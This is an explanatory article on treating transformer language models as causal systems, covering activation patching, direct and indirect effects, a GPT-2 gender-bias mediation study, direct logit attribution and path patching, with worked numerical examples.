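# Breaking down causal effects by layer and token position in language models

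## How a transformer can be treated as a causal system

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Nearly all current models use the transformer architecture, in which many small computations run layer after layer and each adds something to the prediction. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", such a model will usually continue with "Paris". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, try to find which internal computations produced that answer and how much each one mattered. They change one internal quantity, let the rest of the computation run, and measure how much the output changes.

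Dividing the total change in a model's output among the network's parts is hard because computations at different layers and token positions feed into one another. To do this, researchers borrow from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics used to measure how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate step. They first have to describe the network as a system of causes and effects.

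### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A short, common word is typically one token, while a rarer word is split into several. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper that presents a browser tool for running interpretability experiments without programming.

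The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates the vector at each token position. Each layer has two parts. The attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each carrying information from some positions to others. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that processes the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, and the running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it.

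The rule for one layer at one position is short. Let $h_i^{(l)}$ stand for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$. Then, in the form that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give it,

$$a_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{attn}^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad m_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}\big)$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

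where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. (Some models run the two parts side by side, and there the MLP reads $h_i^{(l-1)}$ alone.) One layer at one position is a site. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a prompt of ten tokens gives it 960 sites, each with an attention output and an MLP output that an experimenter can read and replace. After the last layer, a final step that engineers call unembedding turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits, and a standard function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities.

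In these equations, information can move between positions only through attention, because only the attention term takes vectors from other positions as input. The MLP at position $i$ receives only the stream at position $i$, and the addition is also done position by position. Elhage and colleagues consider the limiting case of a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. At best, it learns which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" both end in "in", so if that word is at the same position in both, a model without attention would have to make the same prediction for both. The information that distinguishes "Paris" from "Rome" at the last position must therefore have arrived through attention heads, perhaps in several steps, and perhaps after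 MLPs had transformed it on the way.

A head does this with a weighted sum. At position $i$ it computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head picks up and what it writes, and the weights $A_{ij}$ determine how much it takes from each position. The head obtains the weights by comparing a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from each position $j$. The sum stops at $j = i$ because a causal mask sets the weight of every later position to zero. During training the model predicts the next token at all positions at once, and without the mask it could simply copy the answer from the next position.

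Because of the mask, changing a word in the prompt leaves the activations at all earlier positions unchanged. Attention at layer $l$ reads streams from layer $l-1$, so information can move between positions only by also moving up a layer. The final-layer vector at "Tower" therefore cannot affect the next-token prediction, because no attention head reads it and the model makes that prediction from the last position alone.

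### Structural causal models and the do-operation

Statisticians use structural causal models to describe systems of causes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023), a study of how language models respond to the loss of a layer, defines such a model as a tuple $M = \langle U, V, F, P(u) \rangle$. The exogenous variables $U$ are outside conditions that the model does not explain, and the endogenous variables $V$ are the ones it does. $F$ contains one deterministic function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from its parents, the variables that directly affect it. $P(u)$ is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Once these have values, the functions determine every endogenous variable. The model can be drawn as a causal graph, with an arrow from each parent to each of its children.

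An intervention, in the notation $do(Z = z')$, replaces the function for $Z$ with the constant $z'$. The arrows into $Z$ disappear and the arrows out of it remain, so that everything downstream responds to the new value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a three-step network to illustrate this kind of model:

$$X \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} H_1 \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} H_2 \xrightarrow{\;f_3\;} Y$$

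Each function computes the variable to its right from the one to its left. Suppose $f_1$ doubles its input, $f_2$ adds one and $f_3$ multiplies by three. With $X = 1$, the network computes $H_1 = 2$, $H_2 = 3$ and $Y = 9$. Under $do(H_1 = 4)$, it computes $H_2 = 5$ and $Y = 15$, while $X$ is still 1. Someone who only observed that $H_1$ equals 4 could infer that $X$ was 2. Setting a variable gives no such information about its causes, so the theory uses a separate symbol, $do$, for setting it.

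A transformer fits the definition directly. The prompt is the outside condition. The residual streams, attention outputs, MLP outputs and logits are the endogenous variables, the trained weights supply the functions, and the prompts under study supply the distribution. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, that the network's computation graph is its full causal graph. To intervene, a program runs the model up to a chosen site, replaces the vector there, and continues the run. Replacing the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $i$ can change only activations in later layers, at position $i$ or to its right.

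Setting $H_1$ in the three-step chain completely determines $Y$, but replacing the vector at one position in a transformer does not completely determine the output, because the output also depends on the unchanged vectors at the other positions in that layer.

The causal model is the researcher's description of the language model, and it doesn't imply that the language model reasons about causes. McGrath and colleagues state explicitly that they are not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data.

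Causal effects are in some ways easier to study in language models than in medicine. A doctor who gives a patient a drug never sees how the same patient would have fared without it. Medical researchers therefore have to compare groups of people, rely on randomisation or on assumptions about hidden common causes, and mostly settle for averages. With a language model, researchers can run the same prompt with and without a change and measure the difference for that prompt. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know the complete causal model, including every parameter, can intervene as often as they like in quick succession, and can read all the variables at once.

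Causal analysis of a transformer is complicated by the fact that its variables don't come with defined meanings. The 700th number in a residual stream need not mean anything, whereas blood pressure has a meaning before a trial begins. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the stream's whole vector space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Many neurons also share the stream's dimensions. They estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results.

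A researcher must first decide what counts as one variable. Mueller and colleagues treat the choice among neurons, attention heads, whole layers, and directions in the vector space as an open question. The choice is not trivial, because treating the entire network as a single variable would account for all of its behaviour without explaining any of it. McGrath and colleagues work with whole layers and concede that this is probably too coarse. A researcher who knows the complete graph can answer any question of the form "what if this vector had been that one?", but still has little guidance on which of these questions are worth asking.

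### One patching experiment in three runs

The most common intervention is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with two prompts about landmarks. "The Eiffel Tower is in" is the clean prompt, whose answer we want to explain, and "The Colosseum is in" is the comparison prompt. In this version, the landmark names must have the same number of tokens so that each site in one run has a counterpart in the other.

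1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. The model favours "Paris".
2. Run the model on the comparison prompt and record the output. The model favours "Rome".
3. Run the comparison prompt again, but at one chosen site or component put in the activation saved from the first run. Everything downstream recomputes. Record the output.

If the third run's prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the transplanted activation carried information about the landmark that later layers use. Lincroft and colleagues show that a single transplant can be enough. They take the layer-20 residual stream over "Tower" and put it into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". One such result is only a data point, so experimenters repeat the third run for every layer and position, and over many pairs of prompts.

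Both prompts are in English and ask where a landmark is. Activations that reflect only these shared features will be much the same in both runs, so swapping them has almost no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, regard this as the method's main advantage over ablation with zeros, which removes everything an activation carried. A patch traces the difference between two prompts, so the choice of comparison prompt determines what the experiment can find.

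To measure how far the output moved, researchers often use the logit difference, here

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome})$$

A value of zero means that the model gives both cities the same probability, and each additional unit multiplies the odds in favour of Paris by about 2.7. Zhang and Nanda rescale the patched result by the distance between the two unpatched runs:

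$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{comparison}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{comparison}}}$$

The result, called the restoration effect of the patched site, is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it fully restored the clean answer. Suppose the clean run gives a logit difference of 4, the comparison run gives −4 and the patched run gives 2. The patch has recovered 6 of the 8 units, so the restoration effect is 0.75. The effect can be below 0 if the patch pushes the output the wrong way, or above 1 if it pushes the output past the clean result.

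Why logits, when probabilities are easier to grasp? The reason lies in the residual stream. The final vector at the last position, $T$, is a sum, and apart from a normalisation step the logits are a linear function of it. In models such as the one McGrath and colleagues study, this gives

$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\big(w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Rome}}\big)\cdot\Big(h_T^{(0)} + \sum_{l}\big(a_T^{(l)} + m_T^{(l)}\big)\Big)$$

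where $w_{\text{Paris}}$ and $w_{\text{Rome}}$ are the vectors with which the unembedding step scores the two cities, and $\sigma$ is the scale by which the normalisation divides. With $\sigma$ fixed, each layer at the last position adds its own number of units to the logit difference. Probabilities do not behave in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to one logit: depending on where the model stood before, this may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty. The subtraction also cancels whatever raises both cities alike, such as a component that merely promotes place names.

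Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can mislead when a patch merely damages the computation. In the comparison run the model strongly favours "Rome", so such a patch may lower the logit for "Rome" and thereby raise the logit difference. Suppose the comparison run gives "Paris" a logit of 4 and "Rome" a logit of 8, and a patch lowers "Rome" to 5 while "Paris" stays at 4. The logit difference rises from −4 to −1. On the scale above, with a difference of 4 for the clean run, the patch scores almost 0.4 even though it has not raised the logit for "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits of the individual answers as well.

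### Probing and intervention

An older way to study activations involves no intervention. A researcher collects activations from many prompts and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them, such as the city where a landmark stands. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the city, but the model may not use that information at that site.

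The transformer's layout allows a probe to decode information from a vector that has no effect on the model's answer. For example, the final-layer vector at "Tower" may well contain enough information for a probe to identify Paris every time. But no later computation uses that vector, so patching it cannot change the answer. The probe is a separate component added by the researcher, and it can extract information that the model's own later layers do not.

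*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that a probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of the time found responses to human emotions in the brain scan of a dead fish. The paper takes BERT, a well-known language model, replaces its trained weights with random ones, runs 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and trains a probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe does better than chance, presumably because the random layers scramble the words without erasing them, so a classifier can still pick up on them. Whatever the explanation, the probe cannot have found a mechanism for judging sentiment, because this network has none. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) raises the same concern about models that reason in internal vectors instead of written words,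 where claims about the reasoning often rest on such readouts alone.

Patching directly tests whether a network uses an activation, by checking whether replacing it changes the output. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts causal methods among those that can produce plausible explanations of random networks. For a given prompt and replacement, the change in output is a fact about the network. The explanation a researcher builds from many such facts is less certain, because a large network may contain several routes that can each produce the same answer. If an experimenter disables one route and the output does not change, that route may have been inactive, or another may have produced the answer instead.

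## Total, direct and indirect effects

Statisticians worked out how to separate direct from indirect effects for medical research, long before anyone applied the idea to transformers. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked how much of an exposure's effect on a disease is direct and how much passes through an intermediate variable. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gave definitions that also work for nonlinear systems, which the older methods for linear equations could not handle. To apply these definitions to a language model, researchers treat the prompt as the exposure and a component of the model as the intermediate variable.

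### The drug and the aspirin

Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, and the aspirin may act on the disease or change how well the drug works. The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery between giving it and withholding it, when patients are free to take aspirin as they choose.

To find the drug's direct effect, a researcher must hold aspirin intake fixed, in one of two ways. The first is to prescribe the same aspirin dose to everyone and compare treated with untreated patients. Pearl calls the result the controlled direct effect, and it may depend on that dose. The second is to hold each patient's aspirin at the amount the patient would have taken without the drug, which gives the natural direct effect. A manufacturer who plans to eliminate the headache needs the natural direct effect, because people would still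 take aspirin for other reasons, in amounts that vary from person to person.

Pearl defines the natural indirect effect by withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if treated. Any change in recovery then comes from the extra aspirin alone. There is no controlled indirect effect, because no dose of aspirin can block the drug's direct effect.

The direct and indirect effects may have opposite signs. Pearl recalls an older example, a contraceptive pill that doctors suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also makes clots more likely, so the pill indirectly reduces clots by preventing pregnancies. If the two effects were about the same size, the total effect would be close to zero even if both were large.

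In medicine, the natural effects are very hard to measure. Measuring them requires a patient to go without the drug but take the aspirin dose they would have taken with it, and nobody can know that dose without treating the same patient. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient spends one period on the treatment and another off it, cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions. Activation patching removes this obstacle in language models.

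### Four runs of the model

Let $a$ be the clean prompt and $a'$ the comparison prompt. A component $M$ has activation $M(a)$ on the clean prompt and $M(a')$ on the comparison prompt. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output score when the model runs on the clean prompt with the component's activation set to $M(a')$ and everything downstream recomputed. Combining either prompt with either activation gives four possible runs.

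In the landmark example, the clean run about the Eiffel Tower had a logit difference of 4, the comparison run about the Colosseum had −4, and the patched comparison run had 2. Suppose the remaining run, which uses the clean prompt with that component's comparison value, gives 1.

| | Component has its clean value | Component has its comparison value |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the clean prompt | $Y(a, M(a)) = 4$ | $Y(a, M(a')) = 1$ |
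| Model reads the comparison prompt | $Y(a', M(a)) = 2$ | $Y(a', M(a')) = -4$ |

Each effect is a difference between two of these cells:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect of the prompt change} &= Y(a,M(a)) - Y(a',M(a')) = 8\\
\text{restoration effect} &= Y(a',M(a)) - Y(a',M(a')) = 6\\
\text{removal effect} &= Y(a,M(a)) - Y(a,M(a')) = 3\\
\text{direct effect of the prompt change} &= Y(a,M(a')) - Y(a',M(a')) = 5
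\end{aligned}$$

The restoration effect is the difference along the bottom row of the table. Dividing it by the total effect gives 0.75, the same rescaled figure that Zhang and Nanda's formula gave for this patch. The removal effect is the difference along the top row. Both are indirect effects of the prompt, because only the component's value changes while the prompt stays fixed. They differ in which prompt the rest of the model receives. The direct effect is the difference down the right-hand column, where the prompt changes and the component stays at its comparison value. Using the left-hand column instead, where the component stays at its clean value, gives a direct effect of 2.

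Here the component is worth 6 units when the rest of the model has read about the Colosseum and only 3 when it has read about the Eiffel Tower. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two effects the interaction:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \text{removal effect} - \text{restoration effect}$$

In the example it is 3 − 6 = −3. A negative value can arise when components supply overlapping information on the clean prompt, so that losing one of them has a smaller effect.

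The total effect of 8 can therefore be written in two ways:

$$8 = \underbrace{6}_{\text{restoration}} + \underbrace{5}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{(-3)}_{\text{interaction}} = \underbrace{3}_{\text{removal}} + \underbrace{5}_{\text{direct}}$$

The removal effect and this direct effect always add up to the total effect, because the run $Y(a, M(a'))$ appears in both with opposite signs and cancels. So this breakdown can be exact even when the indirect effect includes a large interaction.

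Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he receives a drug that works only when aspirin is present. If we also assume that aspirin alone does nothing, the patient recovers only with both. With recovery scored as 1 and no recovery as 0, the total effect and the removal effect are both 1, while the natural direct effect and the restoration effect are both 0. The entire benefit comes from the interaction between the drug and the aspirin. An experimenter who tested only restoration would conclude that the aspirin contributes nothing, while one who tested only removal would attribute the entire benefit to it.

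This patient also shows why controlled and natural effects can differ. If a doctor gives him aspirin whether or not he takes the drug, the drug cures him, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is 1, while the natural direct effect is 0. In a language model, zero ablation is like prescribing a dose. A researcher who sets a head's output to zero on both prompts and compares the results measures a controlled direct effect of the prompt change, at a value the head may never take on its own. The four runs above use only values that the component takes on one of the two prompts.

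Epidemiologists sometimes divide the total effect further. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes the statistician Tyler VanderWeele's four-way split into a controlled direct effect, the restoration effect, the interaction above, and a "reference interaction" that depends on the level at which the researcher fixes the intermediate variable. If that level is the variable's level in the untreated condition, the reference interaction is zero, leaving the three-part sum of 6, 5 and −3.

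### What passes through a component, and how a component's effect reaches the output

So far the cause has been the prompt, and the question has been how much of its effect passes through a component. McGrath and colleagues use the same vocabulary for a different question. McGrath and colleagues leave the prompt alone and change the component, then ask how much of that component's effect reaches the output directly and how much arrives through later layers. In a context $u$, here the prompt, they define the total effect of changing a component $Z$ from $z$ to $z'$ as

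$$\mathrm{TE}(z \to z') = Y(u \mid do(Z = z')) - Y(u \mid do(Z = z))$$

When $z$ is the value that the component already has, the second term is the ordinary run, so an ablation measures a total effect in this sense. For the direct effect, McGrath and colleagues change the component and hold all other variables at their values from the ordinary run. For the indirect effect, they keep the component at its ordinary value and set the variables between it and the output to the values they take under the ablation.

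Only a component that writes to the last token position can have a direct effect on the next-token prediction, because information from any other position has to pass through at least one more attention head. A head that writes to the position of "Tower" may therefore be essential to the answer and still have a direct effect of exactly zero. For an attention output at the last position, one can read the direct effect off the sum that makes up the logits. If the normalisation scale $\sigma$ stays fixed, replacing $a_T^{(l)}$ by $\tilde a_T^{(l)}$ changes the logit difference directly by

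$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,(w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Rome}})\cdot\big(\tilde a_T^{(l)} - a_T^{(l)}\big)$$

McGrath and colleagues apply the same algebra to the logit of the model's top-ranked token. The formula is an approximation because $\sigma$ shifts slightly after a replacement in a real run.

The two questions fit together when the replacement comes from the comparison prompt. In the clean run, the total effect of changing $M$ from $M(a)$ to $M(a')$ is

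$$Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a, M(a)) = -\,\text{removal effect}$$

So the removal effect, with its sign reversed, is the total effect of the ablation, and one can go on to divide it by route. (The restoration effect is likewise the total effect of changing the component the other way, from $M(a')$ to $M(a)$, in the comparison run.)

Suppose an attention head at the last position directly adds 3 to the answer's score, and a later MLP that reads the head's output adds another 2. Replacing the head's output with its comparison value removes both contributions and lowers the score by 5. Suppose also that changing the whole prompt lowers the score by 8. Then 5 of those 8 units pass through this head, and they are an indirect effect of the prompt. As an effect of the head, the same replacement has a total effect of −5, which consists of a direct effect of −3 and an indirect effect of −2. One paper could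 therefore correctly report an indirect effect of size 5 for this head, and another could correctly report one of size 2.

The later MLP might also do the opposite and add 2 when the head's contribution is removed. The direct effect of the ablation would still be −3, but the total effect would be only −1. McGrath and colleagues observed this kind of compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters, which is why a breakdown has to state the route of an effect as well as its cause.

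### Gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied Pearl's definitions to language models. It studied gender stereotypes, mainly in OpenAI's GPT-2, in five sizes from 82 million to about 1.6 billion parameters. For the running example, "The nurse said that", the model's output is scored as the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", so a value below 1 is stereotypical.

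For this prompt the model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" gives 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. Vig and colleagues define the total effect of this change to the input as a proportional difference:

$$\frac{y(\text{man}) - y(\text{nurse})}{y(\text{nurse})} = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

(Using the unrounded percentages gives nearly 94; the lower figure comes from rounding the ratios first.) The edit is the treatment, so in the four runs $a$ is "man" and $a'$ is "nurse". For the direct effect, the prompt contains "man" while the component keeps its value from the run with "nurse". For the indirect effect, the prompt contains "nurse" while the component has its value from the run with "man". Vig and colleagues divide each result by the ratio for the unedited prompt and subtract 1, as for the total effect.

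They ran this on neurons, which are the individual numbers in the model's vectors, and on attention heads. For neurons, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, and replaced activations at the profession word. For attention heads, they used longer sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two existing collections for testing gender bias. One example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model scores two continuations, "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The edit changes "she" to "he", and the researchers replaced a head's attention weights rather than its output.

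On the profession prompts, the average total effect was about 112 in GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the model had learned the association in training. The effect was much larger for stereotypically female professions (about 129) than for stereotypically male ones (about 15). Vig and colleagues suggest this may be because the female professions in their list carry stronger stereotypes.

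The effects were much smaller on the Winobias sentences, at 0.25 for GPT-2 small and 1.05 for the largest model. Vig and colleagues had removed every example with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest, which left 87 of 160 examples for GPT-2 small. Without this filter, the total effect in that model was 0.115. The breakdown by heads therefore describes sentences on which the model already showed the bias.

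A few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the others. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Vig and colleagues added heads one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increased the joint indirect effect, and needed only 10 to match the effect of replacing the attention weights of all 144. The first six came from layers 4 and 5. In the randomly initialised model, the effects were not concentrated in a few heads. Among the strongest heads, one attended to the stereotypical candidate ("nurse" in the example), another to the words after it and a third to the other candidate.

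The other 134 heads may still affect the output, since Vig and colleagues report that many heads reduce the effect. A well-chosen group can therefore reach the joint figure while the remaining heads raise and lower the effect by amounts that roughly cancel. The result does show that the effect is concentrated, because ten heads picked at random would be unlikely to reach the same figure.

Vig and colleagues then added up the indirect effects of all heads, each measured separately, and compared the sum with the effect of replacing all the heads together. Across the GPT-2 models, the two differed by 0.7% to 11.3%. They concluded that the heads work mostly independently. In all but the smallest model, the joint indirect effect was larger than the direct effect, so most of the pronoun's influence passed through the attention weights.

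The neurons' separate indirect effects, by contrast, added up to 4.0 in GPT-2 small, against 112.3 for all of them together, and to 2.9 against 225.2 in the largest model. Vig and colleagues describe the neurons as synergistic, meaning they strengthen one another's effects. The score may account for some of the gap. If two neurons each multiply the he-to-she ratio by ten, each has a separate effect of 9, but together they multiply it by a hundred and have an effect of 99. The two contributions would add on a logarithmic scale.

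For heads, the direct and indirect effects also came close to adding up to the total. Vig and colleagues showed that they add up exactly only if the removal effect equals the restoration effect, so that the interaction is zero. They computed both effects for every head on every Winobias example and fitted a straight line, which had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the close match to the prompts, which differed in a single pronoun.

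The pattern of a few strong heads also appeared in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right. Results for BERT and its relatives, which fill in missing words, were mixed and depended on how the researchers scored continuations of several tokens. All of these models are small by today's standards. Later work mainly adopted the study's method and its term for the quantity it measured, the "natural indirect effect".

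### One name for two quantities

The name "natural indirect effect" causes confusion because different authors apply it to different pairs of runs. Pearl's natural indirect effect starts from the untreated condition and gives the intermediate variable its treated value. If the clean prompt counts as the treatment, as is usual in patching studies, this is the restoration effect. In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) use the same name for the removal effect. They tested whether models that judge inferences distinguish "Mia and Lin laughed", which implies that Mia laughed, from "Mia and Lin pushed a rock", which may describe a joint effort. Their indirect effect compares the run on the changed sentence with the same run after the component is reset to its original value.

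Ban and colleagues note this difference, equating their quantity with what Robins and Greenland called the "total indirect effect" and Vig's with the "pure indirect effect". They chose theirs so that direct and indirect effects would always add up to the total, and they attribute this property to measuring effects as logarithms of odds ratios. But the cancellation shown earlier guarantees the same for plain differences. The effects add up because the removal effect is paired with the direct effect that holds the component at its comparison value, and the indirect effect still includes the interaction.

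Vaidyanathan and colleagues also use "natural indirect effect" for removal. They follow VanderWeele's convention, which is common in epidemiology. For example, *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* uses the term for the sum of the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction when studying whether smoking leads to strokes by widening small blood vessels. Researchers who use patching often avoid these terms and call restoration "denoising" and removal "noising".

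| Source | Name for the restoration effect | Name for the removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Robins and Greenland | pure indirect effect | total indirect effect |
| Pearl | natural indirect effect | no separate name |
| Vig and colleagues | natural indirect effect | no separate name |
| Ban and colleagues | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect |
| *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect |
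| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | pure indirect effect, denoising | natural indirect effect, noising |

The table takes the treated condition as the clean one, which is debatable for Vig's study. The treatment there replaces "nurse" with "man", but the researchers want to explain the model's answer to the "nurse" prompt. Someone who therefore calls the nurse prompt clean would describe the same measurement as a removal effect with its sign reversed. The "indirect effect" of McGrath and colleagues belongs in neither column, because it is the part of a component's own effect that travels through later layers.

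A study's conclusions can depend on which effect it measures. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by restoration and by removal on gender-bias prompts from Vig's work, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.603, where 1 would mean identical order. The prompts used in the two runs being compared are a safer guide to which effect a paper reports than the name it gives the effect. If both runs use the clean prompt, it is a removal effect, and if both use the comparison prompt, it is a restoration effect.

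## Tracing the routes by which a component reaches the output

Two attention heads can do quite different jobs even if removing either one has an equally large effect. One may write the answer at the last position, while the other only changes where a later head attends. To tell them apart, researchers follow each head's output through the network and measure how much of its effect travels along each route. The effect along the shortest route, which passes through no other component, is simple to calculate.

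### The direct route

The final residual stream at the last token position is a sum, $z = \sum_k c_k$, with one vector $c_k$ per component. The first of these is the embedding, the vector for the last token itself. Before unembedding, the model normalises $z$. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its $d$ entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number. With these learned numbers on the diagonal of a matrix $G$, and with $w_y$ as the unembedding vector of token $y$, the logit is

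$$\mathrm{logit}_y = \frac{1}{\sigma(z)}\,(G w_y)\cdot z = \sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma(z)}\,(G w_y)\cdot c_k, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}$$

Everything in this formula is linear except $\sigma(z)$, which depends on all the components at once. If a researcher freezes $\sigma$ at its value from the ordinary run, every component gets its own term, and the terms add up exactly to the logit. This is direct logit attribution. (GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the mean of the entries. That step is linear too, so the same split works there, apart from a constant.)

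Suppose the embedding contributes 1 before scaling, head A 4, head B 6 and an MLP −3, and that $\sigma$ is 2. The score is (1 + 4 + 6 − 3)/2 = 4. With the scale frozen, removing head B subtracts exactly its term, 6/2 = 3, and leaves a score of 1.

In a real run, the model recomputes the scale from the whole vector after the removal. Suppose the stream has 32 entries and the score depends only on the first, which equals 8. If the squares of the other 31 add up to 64, then $\sigma = \sqrt{(64+64)/32} = 2$, as before. Without head B, the first entry is 2, the scale falls to $\sqrt{(4+64)/32} \approx 1.46$, and the score is about 1.37. The score drops by 2.63 rather than 3 because the smaller divisor enlarges the three surviving terms by about 37%.

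| Component | Contribution before scaling | Term with σ frozen at 2 | Loss after removal, with a new σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Head A | 4 | 2 | 1.47 |
| Head B | 6 | 3 | 2.63 |
| MLP | −3 | −1.5 | −0.57 |
| Sum | 8 | 4 | 3.80 |

The terms computed with a frozen scale add up to the score, unlike the actual drops in score from removing each component. A component's frozen term can differ from its actual drop by much more than it does here. If the other 31 entries were all zero, removing head B would leave the score unchanged, because normalisation keeps only a vector's direction. In practice, one component usually makes up a small part of a residual stream with hundreds or thousands of entries, so removing it changes the scale little.

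The term also differs slightly from a direct effect measured with a patch. Replacing head B's output with zeros removes its whole term, while patching in an activation from another prompt substitutes a new term. If that activation contributes 1 before scaling, the direct effect is (1 − 6)/2 = −2.5. McGrath and colleagues expect the difference to be small when the other prompt is well chosen, because its activations should not promote the same answer.

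A head that writes at an earlier position has no term in this sum, because a later head must first carry its output to the last position. The later head is then credited with everything it delivers. Likewise, within a single position, an MLP is fully credited with what it writes, even if it only transformed information that an earlier head had brought there. Direct attribution identifies the last component to write a piece of information, but finding where that information originated takes other methods.

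### Paths through a residual network

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, illustrate longer routes with a network of two layers. Each layer adds its output to its input, as in a transformer:

$$G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x), \qquad A(x) = f_0(x) + x$$

Writing this out in full, and giving each appearance of the input its own label, produces

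$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

The input has four copies, one for each path to the output: through both layers ($x_3$), through the second layer only ($x_2$), through the first only ($x_1$), and past both ($x_0$). In path patching, a researcher tests one path by setting its copy to the comparison input and the other three to the clean input.

For example, let $f_0$ double its input and $f_1$ square it, with a clean input of 1 and a comparison input of 0. The clean output is $3^2 + 3 = 12$, and the comparison output is 0. Changing only $x_3$ gives $(0+1)^2 + 2 + 1 = 4$, a loss of 8. Changing only $x_2$ lowers the output by 5, only $x_1$ by 2, and only $x_0$ by 1. The four losses add up to 16, which is 4 more than the clean output. The extra 4 is the cross term in $(2+1)^2$, which disappears when either input to $f_1$ becomes 0 and is therefore included in two of the losses.

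Measuring the path through both layers requires $f_0$ to have two values in the same run. The second layer has to receive the comparison value, 0, while the bypass around that layer still carries the clean value, 2. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness. In medicine, this conflict can make a path's effect impossible to determine. If a drug changes blood pressure, and blood pressure affects survival both through the kidneys and in other ways, no patient can have the treated pressure for the kidneys and the untreated pressure for everything else. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) traces the recanting witness criterion to Avin and colleagues (2005) and objects that adding a variable to the model can make an effect unidentifiable, even though more information should help. It proposes a different definition, based on intervening on the path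 itself, that avoids this restriction.

Researchers can avoid this problem in a neural network by computing both values in separate runs and supplying each where it is needed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do this systematically by duplicating every shared part of the network so that each component that reads from it has its own copy. The path's effect is then a well-defined number, but it describes a mixed state that the network would not normally reach on any prompt.

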